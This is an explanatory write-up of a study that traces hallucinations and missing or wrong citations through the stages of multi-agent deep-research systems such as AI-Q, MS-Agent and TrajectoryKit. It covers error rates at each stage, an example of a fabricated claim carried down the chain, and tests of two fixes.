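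The method compares a sentence with the text that its author received, which may be notes or summaries, instead of with the original web pages. GPT-5 mini makes the judgments:

1. It finds the input text that supports the sentence. If the support is missing or incomplete, the error is a hallucination.
2. It sets aside any supporting text that had no citation. If the rest is no longer enough, the error is reliance on uncited input.
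3. It looks for the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is uncited output.
4. It keeps only the supporting text whose citations also appear with the sentence. If that isn't enough, the error is insufficient citations.

Suppose the writer of a report receives three notes: "The Harlow Bridge opened to cars in 1934 [A]", "Its main span is 412 metres [B]" and "It has never charged a toll", with no source. The four errors could then look like this:

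| Error | Sentence in the report |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | "The bridge opened to cars in 1931 [A]." |
| Reliance on uncited input | "The bridge has never charged a toll [A]." |
| Uncited output | "The bridge opened to cars in 1934." |
| Insufficient citations | "The bridge, which has a 412-metre main span, opened to cars in 1934 [A]." |

To trace a bad sentence in the final report, the researchers first test the model that wrote it. If that model made an error, they stop. If not, they test the model that wrote the supporting text, and continue back towards the web pages. On 50 sentences, the method gave the same label as human annotators 76% of the time, so small differences in the results mean little.

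#### Which steps lose the evidence

For each of 20 questions, the researchers sampled up to ten sentences or extracts from each kind of model. The table shows the percentage with errors. The orchestrator is the model that coordinates the others and writes the final report.

| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from one page | 3.8 | 6.4 | not tested |
| Summaries of one page | none | 0.9 | 14.9 |
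| Summaries of several pages | 62.0 | none | none |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Draft by a separate writer | none | 61.6 | none |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Errors were rare when a model worked from a single page and common when it combined several. The extracts had an easier test than the notes because software already tracked which page each extract came from, so an extract could fail only by losing necessary context. But only 0.9% of MS-Agent's summaries of single pages contained an error, even though a model wrote them in its own words, so rewording does not necessarily break the link to the source.

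Most of the errors in AI-Q's notes were hallucinations. About 56% of the researcher's sentences, calculated from the published shares, contained something its input did not fully support. The researcher ran on a small model, Nemotron Nano 30B, while the orchestrator ran on GPT-5.2. Hirsch and colleagues think model strength explains much of the difference between the two roles, but they did not test the same model in both.

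#### Why the orchestrator gets most of the blame

In AI-Q, the orchestrator accounted for 84.7% of the errors traced from the final reports and the researcher for only 14.8%, even though the researcher's notes had more than twice the orchestrator's error rate. One reason is that the orchestrator uses only some of the notes. Another is that the tracing works backward from the final report and stops at the first error it finds. If the researcher invented a fact and the orchestrator then left out its citation, the tracing counts only the orchestrator's error. The 84.7% therefore reflects where the last detected error occurred, and fixing the orchestrator could expose earlier ones.

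About 70% of the orchestrator's errors in AI-Q's reports concerned citations, and the rest were hallucinations. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes, using markers such as "[Note: 02e74b]" that mean nothing to a reader. Software could replace these markers with the web addresses stored in the notes. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a small model throughout, often invented a precise statistic and attached it to a real source. Hallucinations made up 95% of its traced errors.

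Some errors passed through the whole chain. In one AI-Q run, a search service summarized several pages about a US Space Force office and added that the office would feed tracking data into shared databases, which none of the pages mentioned. The researcher model copied the claim into its notes with links to the pages, and the orchestrator model passed on the claim and the links. Both models accurately repeated what they had received, but the reader got a claim cited to real news articles that did not support it.

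### Keeping the evidence attached

Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. In one, they told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. In the other, they gave the orchestrator extracts from the cited pages in place of the researcher's notes. AI-Q normally attaches these extracts to the end of each note, so the second change removed the paraphrase and added no new evidence.

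| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |
| Extracts in place of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |

Each change raised recall by about 5 points with almost no effect on quality. The standard errors of the recall scores are 3 to 4 points, so the gains could be partly due to chance. The researchers did not test the two changes together.

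The instruction reduced uncited sentences more than other kinds of error. They fell from 48% of the orchestrator's errors to 13%, while citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%. The other two kinds of citation error, uncited input and insufficient citations, must therefore have grown from about 22% of its errors to 47%. The model seems to have added citations where it had previously left them out, but not always ones that covered the whole sentence. The researcher's share of the traced errors also rose, from 14.8% to 23.0%, as one would expect if the orchestrator's errors had previously hidden some of the researcher's.

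A more reliable design would rely less on instructions and keep the numbered passages and exact quotations of simpler systems through every step. Software would reject any note without both a passage number and the quotation it relies on, and the writer would receive that quotation with the note or in place of it. A support checker would then compare the finished report with the stored passages, because the false claim about the Space Force would have passed a check against the notes.

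Giving the writer extracts instead of notes keeps the existence and quotation guarantees intact through the chain, but the writer then has more text to read and has to combine the sources itself, which is the kind of work where the other models made most of their mistakes. This may still be worthwhile in AI-Q, because the writer is a much stronger model than the note-taker. There is less reason to expect an improvement in a system like TrajectoryKit, where the same small model does both jobs.
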